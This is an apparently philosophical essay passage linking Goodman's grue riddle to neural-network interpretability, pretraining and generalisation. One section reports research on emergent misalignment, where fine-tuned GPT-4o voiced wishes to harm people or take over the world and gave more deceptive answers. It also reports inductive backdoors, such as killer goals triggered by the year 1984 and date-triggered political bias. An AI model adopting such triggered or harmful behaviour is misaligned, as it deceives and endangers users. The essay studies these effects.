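The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while a clock network kept 100 per cent. They could also steer training towards either algorithm by controlling how much the network's attention, the weight given to each part of the input, can vary with the input. Fixed attention produced pizza networks and ordinary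 attention produced clock networks.

Both kinds of network give the right answer for all 59² = 3,481 pairs, so they have the same extension and are not rival projections. They resemble "green" and *vert*, which Goodman's rule treats alike. The mechanism is still evidence about untested inputs. A tester who has tried only a few hundred pairs on a pizza network should look for errors among the nearly opposite ones, and an engineer who wants to shrink the network should expect those pairs to fail first. These warnings don't apply in the same way to a clock network, whose accuracy does not depend on the distance between a and b.

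Researchers have since disputed whether the two mechanisms are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the signals entering the first layer after attention formed a flat disc for a single frequency, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. Both networks responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs use the same algorithm, and that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

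They found a different shape only in a network that received the representations of the two numbers side by side instead of added together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the whole range of networks. Researchers in this dispute agree on every output, but they have found it harder to agree on the steps that produce it, even for a network with one layer of attention and a task that a computer can check completely.

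### Predicting what a network does with unfamiliar strings

We can run a modular addition network on every pair of inputs in seconds, so we don't need its mechanism to learn its outputs. A more useful test is whether a network's internal workings on familiar inputs predict its outputs on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false.

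Two rules fitted the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones, so that each opening parenthesis is matched by a later closing one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

| String | Like the training strings? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
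|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | true | true | true |
| (() | yes | false | false | true |
| ))( | yes | false | false | false |
|)( | no | true | false | true |
| )( | no | true | false | false |

All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of each symbol but did not nest properly. One large group of networks followed the counting rule and labelled nearly all of these strings true, while another mostly followed the nesting rule and labelled them false.

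A small third group labelled an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. These networks cannot have used that rule on the training strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. They applied one rule to familiar strings and another to the rest, much as "grue" does with stones, though nobody designed them to. All of them had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule was a crude method from early in training, which later training suppressed only on strings of the familiar kind. Other one-layer networks often went through a similar phase before they began counting.

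To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, which set how much each symbol contributes to the final answer. In some heads, the weights separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Li and colleagues called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. The attention patterns also predicted the rule better than the networks' size and training settings alone.

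Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. Some had heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the network wrote the question. These networks tended to follow the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences.

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, a network without them should stop following it. To check, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. The result depended on the type of head:

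- *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to the positions where closing parentheses are ahead. When Li and colleagues ablated networks with these heads, the networks followed the nesting rule less often.
- *Sign-matching* heads attend to those positions only if closing parentheses are still ahead at the end of the string, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* often after ablation.

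The second type had predicted the nesting rule just as well as the first while working against it. In the question task, ablation left the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences essentially unchanged. Li and colleagues compare their method with genetics, in which researchers can link red hair to a person's tolerance of painkillers without claiming that the hair causes the tolerance. They consider a description of a network good if it predicts what the network will do, whether or not the network works that way.

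This result supports a weaker claim than the one about internal steps. The heads were a symptom of the rule, and they are evidence for it because the two were correlated across a large group of networks. Li and colleagues could confirm that correlation only by running the networks on strings for which the rules give different answers. Someone who finds a hierarchical head in a new network is projecting from those networks to this one, and the inference is reliable only to the extent that the new network resembles them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clearly defined rules, and that this kind of analysis may be harder in larger models, where individual heads have a smaller role.

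### Explanations that fit only familiar data

Most explanations of a network leave something out. To make a network's internal signals readable, researchers often keep only the few directions in which the signals vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

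They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep, and measured how well the networks predicted closing brackets. They then compressed the signals that determine attention in the second layer to four dimensions. On bracket structures seen in training, the compressed version almost always made the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it.

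In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to the earlier symbol with the highest weight. This version matched the original network on new structures, but did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Relying on it would have led someone to expect too much of the network, whereas the first simplification would have led them to expect too little.

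The same problem appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Compressing an attention head changed the predictions more often in the new languages than in Java. The worst case was a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. After they compressed it, the model made its original prediction for repeated words 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language.

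One likely cause is that the most variable directions depend on the inputs used to find them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two most variable directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. A signal that never varies in training, such as the colour of the top-left pixel, adds nothing to the variation and would be among the first dropped. In such cases the simplified explanation and the network are like Goodman's rival hypotheses, in that they agree on the training data but could differ on new inputs.

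### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may fit a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive "or". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations.

One approach is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then to interpret each of its units as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

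The other approach starts from a candidate algorithm. Exclusive "or" can be computed, for instance, as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", which have different intermediate results. Researchers look for units whose values match the intermediate results, then swap in the values those units take on another input. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the match is perfect. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 arrangements.

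As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because a difference of one unit is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different account.

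How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. All these explanations give the same answers for the four inputs that exclusive "or" allows, just as the clock and the pizza give the same sums. Someone who needs only those answers can use any of them. But the network accepts any two numbers, and a circuit that matches it on zeros and ones may not match it on 0.5 and 3. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict and control the network may not need a unique explanation, but that understanding it may require stricter criteria.

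The search for a mechanism can also fail completely. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant a difference in a network's behaviour that no efficient procedure will find, in some cases even with access to the weights.

### Whether a description of the steps is another projection

These results suggest a general objection to reading the extrapolation from the mechanism. The weights give the exact calculation for every input, but following them amounts to running the network. An explanation such as "this head attends to the positions where closing parentheses are ahead" is useful because it is shorter, but it comes from checking some inputs and extending the pattern to the rest. Under a rival explanation, the head does this on strings like those already examined and something else on other strings. The evidence fits both, so Goodman's riddle applies to the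 explanation as well as to the outputs.

The networks of Li and colleagues show that such a rival can be true. The unfamiliar strings all ended with equal counts of opening and closing parentheses, so a sign-matching head should have attended to the positions where closing parentheses did not outnumber opening ones. A quarter of the heads that had matched signs on familiar strings consistently did the reverse.

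The choice of vocabulary matters here too, apart from Kripke's doubt about what the words for the steps mean. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use a much messier method than networks that add, because their internal signals contained waves of every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent messiness came from describing the signals in terms suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by these exponents instead of by size turns multiplication into addition, and only a few frequencies remain. An interpreter who searches for simple mechanisms in the weights will therefore find only those that the chosen vocabulary makes simple.

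The usual reply is that explanations of a network can be tested by intervention, which Goodman's emeralds did not allow. A researcher can set an internal signal to any value, including one that no familiar input produces, and observe the output. If the flipped rule depends on a signal from the top-left pixel, changing that signal will reverse the answer, and a description that omits the signal will predict the wrong answer. In Goodman's terms, the intervention supplies a negative case, which eliminates the hypothesis at the first stage. The ablations of modular addition were tests of this kind, since they could have shown that the network did not need the five frequencies.

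Intervention does add evidence, as the reply says, but researchers usually intervene while the network processes familiar inputs, and the results may not hold for others. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in their networks, accuracy fell by only 0.6 per cent on average on familiar strings but often changed a lot on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but not on others. An engineer who ablated the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they did not matter. Some of the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found had also passed every intervention in the test.

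*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a translation model with two competing explanations. In one, the model uses a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, and in the other it uses gender directly. Both explanations held up when researchers repeated the analysis, and deciding between them required inputs outside the familiar data, where their predictions differ. The owner again needs inputs that separate the explanations, but now has an idea of where to look. Knowing that some networks fall back on the first symbol, or that pizza networks have trouble with opposite points, narrows a search through an enormous number of inputs to a few specific tests.

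Some facts about a mechanism do cover every input. Take again the network with one layer of ReLU units, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ). If the top-left pixel changes by δ, each unit changes by at most |wⱼ₁δ|, where wⱼ₁ is the weight that connects the pixel to unit j. The output therefore changes by at most

|δ| · Σⱼ |aⱼ wⱼ₁|.

If the sum is zero, the network ignores the pixel in every possible photograph. If it is small, the pixel can reverse the answer only when the score is already close to zero. These conclusions are not projected from a sample of photographs, so they have no grue-like rivals. Simple bounds like this usually become too loose to be useful for networks with many layers, and someone still has to know which input to check.

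A correct account of the mechanism does not by itself show whether its extrapolation deserves trust. The trigonometric algorithm is right about the untried pairs because of how addition works, which we knew before anyone looked inside the network. If two networks predict different folds for a protein, reading their mechanisms might show that one relies on a relation chemists already accept and the other on an accident of how a laboratory recorded its data. That would be a good reason to prefer the first network, but it would depend on what we already know about chemistry.

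## Treating earlier learning as a record of past projections

Engineers rarely train a language model for a task from random weights. They usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which has already used some features of sentences millions of times to predict words. If several rules fit the fine-tuning examples, this history may determine which one the model extends to new cases. Pretraining would then be the closest parallel to entrenchment.

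### Learning which features to use

Researchers first tested this idea on models much smaller than today's. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, classification tasks in which two rules fit every training sentence. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" somewhere before "a", while sentences labeled 0 had neither property. The researchers then tested the model on sentences with only one of the two properties. They made 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length or title case.

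They varied the model's history by pretraining three models on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared these with the public RoBERTa, which had learned from about 30 billion. Each model did control tasks in which a single feature predicted the label. Most models passed these, though those with less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. Models that passed could evidently detect the grammatical features, but when both rules fitted the training sentences, the twelve models with less pretraining mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent tendency towards the grammatical rule, though it still often followed the surface rule.

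Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical rule began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reached at 1%, the largest share in the experiment |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

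In one task, ten sentences in 10,000 were enough to make the public RoBERTa adopt the grammatical rule. Under Goodman's rule, a single such sentence would eliminate the surface hypothesis, because it is a negative case. A network does not first eliminate violated hypotheses. Its earlier learning and the new evidence together determine which rule it follows, and a model with little earlier training can keep following a rule that some of its own training examples violate.

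*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) likewise found that most of the improvement in how easily a simple classifier can read features from such models comes within the first 100 million words. Models acquire the features early but begin to rely on them much later. In between, they are like a philosopher who understands "grue" but has never projected it. Exposure alone also does not explain which features the models relied on. They relied heavily on title case but seldom on length, even though every sentence in the pretraining text had a length.

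Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict the outcome from the state of the model before fine-tuning. They measured how easily a classifier built on the model can learn to detect a feature, using a form of description length. The classifier receives labelled sentences in successive blocks, and the cost of each block is the number of bits needed to state its labels to someone who has the classifier trained on the blocks before it:

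MDL = −Σᵢ log₂ p(labels of block i | classifier trained on blocks 1 to i − 1).

A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low total description length (MDL). Lovering and colleagues called the feature that determines the label t and the misleading one s, and measured the relative extractability of t as MDL(s)/MDL(t). They then found the smallest share of examples with s but not t that a model needed before it relied on t alone. Across 20 pairs of features, models generally needed fewer of these examples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When t was the easier feature, models relied on it even if s and t always occurred together in the fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the measure to models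 that learn from rewards.

Lovering and colleagues warn that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to choose one feature over another. Their results also show that extractability depends on more than past use. In one experiment, they trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the misleading feature. When the true feature was the presence of a 1, the network learned to use it even if only one training example in a thousand separated the two features. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the network still relied on the 2 even after a large share of such examples. Since this network had no earlier learning, some of what looks like a record of past projections in a pretrained model may just be that some features are easier to compute.

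### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of a pretrained model extending a pattern much further than its examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had already had safety training, to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. Afterwards, when asked unrelated questions, it sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational.

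All the fine-tuning examples were requests for code, so they fitted at least two rules. The first is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before, and the second is to behave harmfully in general. Only the first rule includes a boundary that the examples never crossed, like Goodman's t. But most people would have expected the model to learn the first rule, because a programmer who agrees to write bad code doesn't usually start behaving harmfully in other ways, such as praising tyranny.

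In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with more questions and 12 open models, each trained with two seeds. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out general damage from fine-tuning. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with deceptive answers rising by 23.1 percentage points. Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became misaligned on both seeds. The original experiment's best-known figure, 20 per cent misaligned answers, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked as interesting, but the share was only 6 per cent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

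The timing of misalignment is evidence against a simple version of the parallel. If pretraining had made "harmful" the better-entrenched predicate, a model should have extended it as soon as it learned from the examples. In one run of the largest open model, misalignment was still undetectable after 8 of 40 training steps, when the model had acquired 93 per cent of its final skill at writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. The early and late models are close to rival projections, since both write insecure code but differ on almost everything else.

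Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why training moves towards the broad rule when a narrow one would also fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), they trained a model to give harmful answers only on the training topic by adding a penalty for any change in its answers on other topics. This model fitted the harmful examples, so the narrow rule could be learned. But the general rule achieved a lower loss for a change of the same size to the model, and its loss rose less when they disturbed the model at random. The internal direction that produced general misalignment also affected the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow direction did. The first two findings, on efficiency and stability, are closer to simplicity. The third comes closest to entrenchment, because it suggests that the model already used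 the general distinction before it was trained on the harmful examples.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by other means. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied the schedule of training step sizes. No schedule made the model clearly less misaligned elsewhere without making it fit the advice less well. They also recorded the internal signals that each test question produced before fine-tuning. A simple statistical model using only these signals accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning. Earlier learning therefore predicts part of how the model extrapolates, and they attribute some of the rest to the particular examples in the fine-tuning data.

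How far the new behaviour spreads also depends on how the model groups requests. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful examples for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). A model that had learned to tutor harmfully in one subject usually tutored harmfully in the others too, but its misbehaviour carried over less to other tasks. Testing the same task in other subjects is therefore a good first step in finding where else a narrowly trained model will misbehave.

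A rival explanation is that nothing new spreads, and fine-tuning weakens the safety training so that older behavior from pretraining returns. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this in one respect, because the models that were best aligned at first deteriorated most. But Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually scored differently from the original pretrained model, and that the correlation between fine-tuned and pretrained scores on individual questions averaged only about 0.3. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and notes that measured rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

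### Old bird names and the year 1984

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) has examples even closer to grue. In one, a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for bird species often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as a person of that time would", and the model extended the second.

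In another experiment, where the rule depended on a date, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the robot that protects people in *Terminator 2*. In the first film, set in 1984, the same character tries to kill people. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, although no training example had shown such behaviour. The researchers call this an *inductive backdoor*, because the model inferred both the trigger and the response from what it already knew. They trained another model to name Israeli dishes when the date in the prompt fell in 2027 and other dishes for earlier years. It then gave Israel-centred answers to political questions dated 2027.

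Given the films, "protect people, except in 1984" is the natural rule, even though it looks as contrived as grue and every training example fitted the plainer rule "protect people". The plainer rule conflicts with the first film, in which the robot does not protect people. Goodman's rule excludes "all gallead melts at about 30 °C" for a similar reason, since that hypothesis fits the samples but conflicts with what chemists know about lead. To foresee the change, a tester would have had to recognise the character and think of the year.

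A date can play the role of Goodman's t in a language model because dates leave traces in text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates the year a model associates with the present from the verb tenses it pairs with different years. For 13 models, this estimate differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. A model can therefore behave differently depending on whether a date in its prompt falls before or after some point, even if its developers never considered dates.

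### Projections and occurrences

Goodman counted only projections, which is why "grue" has no record despite its many appearances in philosophy. Pretraining mixes projections with mere occurrences. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token before the loss compares them with the actual token. This tests the features behind the prediction on a further case, much like a projection. But the training text includes much that nobody projected. A screenwriter who gives a robot murderous goals in 1984 adopts no hypothesis about robots, so Goodman would not count the script, but pretraining gives a line from it the same weight as a line from a chemistry textbook.

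How a model represents something also seems to matter more than how often it occurs in the text. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examined new relations derived from ones the model already knew, such as the one between a country and its capital. The model generalised a new relation better after fine-tuning if a weighted sum of its internal signals could already give the answers for the old one. This correlation stayed between 0.77 and 0.91 after the researchers controlled separately for how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, how well the model recalled the old answers, and how many subjects and answers there were. When a fine-tuned model was wrong, it tended to give the same answer as the weighted sum.

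The new relations resemble "gallium", which had no record of its own but inherited one from "pure metal". The resemblance is limited, though, because entrenchment depends only on a predicate's extension, whereas how a model handles a new task also depends on how it encodes what it has learned. Two models that recall the same facts equally well can still differ in whether a weighted sum recovers those facts, and models that differ in this way will probably extend new relations differently.

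A direct test of a record's effect would change the record and hold everything else fixed. Askin and colleagues came close to this with an artificial language in which each task had two equally good answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. They pretrained small models on different mixtures of the two kinds of answer and trained all of them to give only one kind, the same for every model. They then retrained each model to give the other kind in a single subject, to see how far that change would spread to other subjects.

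On the hardest task, the second kind of answer appeared in about 7 per cent of cases in the other subjects when it had made up 32.5 per cent of the pretraining examples, and in about 15 per cent when it had made up all of them. Some of this increase could have come from stronger learning in the retrained subject, but the rate in the other subjects still grew from 20 to 37 per cent of the rate in that subject. On the easiest task, this share stayed between 15 and 18 per cent for every pretraining mixture. So a longer history of giving an answer can make a model extend it further, but so far this has been shown only for some tasks and in a small model with an invented language.

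Entrenchment also changes slowly, as people take up new predicates and drop old ones, but a model's tendencies can change within a few training steps. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on harmless examples from almost any subject and task, misalignment fell to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. They suggest that good behaviour spread more easily than bad because the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment. If so, the older record does outlast brief contrary training, as it would for Goodman, but a tester cannot assume that a model still has its tendencies from pretraining.

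### Whose record counts

A pretrained language model learns from sentences that people wrote with words they had already projected. Its training text contains many predictions about green things and hardly any about grue ones. If the model then extends "green" to new emeralds, it is copying those past projections, so its choice gives no independent reason to trust them. A gemologist and a language model that agree on the colour of the next emerald may both be relying on the same record.

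This need not trouble a follower of Goodman, for whom agreement with accepted practice is all the justification there is. A problem arises when the model's record differs from people's. Soligo and colleagues mention a survey in which experts, asked beforehand, failed to predict emergent misalignment. The experts judged by how people would extend "writes insecure code", but the model extended it differently. The model's own history is the relevant record for predicting what it will do, but that history is no reason to believe or approve of the result unless someone has reason to trust the process that produced it.

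There is also no single human record to copy. Pretraining text includes writing by chemists, novelists and people who believe that the earth is flat, roughly in proportion to how much of it is available. Goodman spoke of what "we" have projected and didn't need to choose between communities, because almost everyone projects "green". But communities differ in what they project about the fold of a protein or the risk of a loan, and a model pretrained on all their writing has averaged records that Goodman's rule would have kept apart.

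### Quine and the usefulness of colours

Willard Van Orman Quine, an American philosopher and a colleague of Goodman's at Harvard, gave a reason to put more trust in the record of human projections. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that green things form a kind and grue things do not, and that people have a partly innate sense of which things are similar. As Buckner recounts the argument, evolution shaped this sense. Creatures whose groupings led to bad predictions about food and danger tended to leave fewer descendants, so the groupings that seem natural to us are mostly ones that worked. Entrenchment would then reflect this past success and not only historical accident.

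The obvious objection is that all of this selection took place before t, so a creature disposed to expect green emeralds until t and blue ones afterwards would have found as much food as one disposed to expect green throughout. Anyone who says that evolution would not have produced such a creature relies on what biologists know about how animals detect colour, which itself rests on induction. Quine accepted this. He thought philosophy has no standpoint outside science from which to justify it, and he liked Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea.

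The same objection applies to pretraining, where loss on text takes the place of survival. Every training document predates some cut-off, and a feature that behaves differently on later documents would have reduced the loss just as much. A long record of successful prediction is therefore evidence only about the kinds of input that varied during it.

Quine expected mature sciences to replace our innate, everyday sense of similarity with their own theories. Colour matters for finding fruit but matters little in fundamental physics. Whales look like fish, but biologists group them with mammals. If scientists can replace the groupings that evolution supplied, a network might also start from different groupings and do better.

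### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment suggesting that networks do use other groupings. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, though the photograph looked unchanged to people. Researchers had generally assumed that networks made such mistakes by responding to accidental noise in their training data.

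Ilyas and colleagues altered the pixels of photographs imperceptibly until a trained network classified each one as a target class, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then relabelled each photograph with its target class, so most looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. On a standard collection with ten classes, where guessing gives 10 per cent, the new network was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent after ordinary training.

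In a second version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so every dog, for instance, got the same new label. A network that relied on what people see in the pictures would have learned consistently wrong answers. The new network was still right on 44 per cent of the ordinary photographs. It must have learned from patterns that the alterations had added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of the target class. In ordinary training data, the visible and invisible features agree, so rules based on either are rival projections. Buckner reports that research groups that tried to challenge the results replicated and extended them instead.

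Buckner asks whether such features are real or are artefacts of the way networks process images. Successful prediction doesn't settle this, because artefacts can be predictive too. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light source is, although there is no streak of light in the scene. Buckner used to get migraines with visual disturbances on one cycling route in Germany, where the sun flickered through the trees. For him, the disturbances were a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day, even though they weren't part of the forest.

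A feature that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans. A biologist who ignored these contrasts would misunderstand how the birds choose mates. Some of what networks respond to may also be partly visible to people. In an experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images and did well above chance for most of them.

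Buckner recommends investigating where such features come from, as engineers did when a checkerboard pattern spoiled computer-generated pictures. They traced the pattern to one step in the network's calculation and changed that step. He also suggests triangulation, a practice from sociology in which researchers study the same question with several imperfect methods and trust an answer more if every method gives it. Finally, he suggests intervention, since changing a real cause of a protein's fold should change the fold, whereas treating his migraines would not change the forest.

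Triangulation works only if the methods fail in different ways, and networks trained on the same photographs often share their faults. The surgeons' ink in the pictures of skin cancer would mislead almost any network trained on them, however different its design. Intervention shows more directly that the ink is an artefact, because wiping it off the skin leaves the tumour where it was. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to do without interventions. He also accepts that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose of the inquiry, so lens flare may not be an artefact to a film director who wants it.

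Networks may also add to the human record. If chemists rely on a network to predict folds, they in effect project whatever feature its predictions depend on. Since Goodman assigns the record to classes of things, that feature could become entrenched even though nobody has a word for it. Entrenchment would then favour the feature whether or not it is an artefact, so there is good reason to carry out Buckner's tests before chemists come to rely on the network routinely.

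### Building known categories into the data

Dan Li wants people to settle more of the categories before training starts, using what they already know about the subject. In *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, she uses "data ontology" to mean the way people form categories and turn information into data. She treats the surplus of hypotheses that fit the same data, their conflicting predictions and the no-free-lunch result as three aspects of Goodman's riddle, and argues that a good data ontology can reduce all three. Her examples of helpful categories come from climate science.

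Xu and colleagues did something similar when they gave a network the terms of Newton's law. They supplied what Goodman would call a well-entrenched predicate, which left the network less to project for itself. The record of past human projections then enters through data that others can inspect, whereas with a pretrained model it enters through billions of words that nobody has read in full.

This remedy depends on knowing which features are relevant. A dermatologist can tell engineers to leave out the ink, but nobody could have told the designers of protein networks which patterns along a chain of amino acids matter. Buckner points out that human perception and reasoning evolved for other problems and may suit such subjects badly. Restricting the inputs to familiar categories could therefore remove the features that make a network useful. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs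 after removing the features that people cannot see, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.
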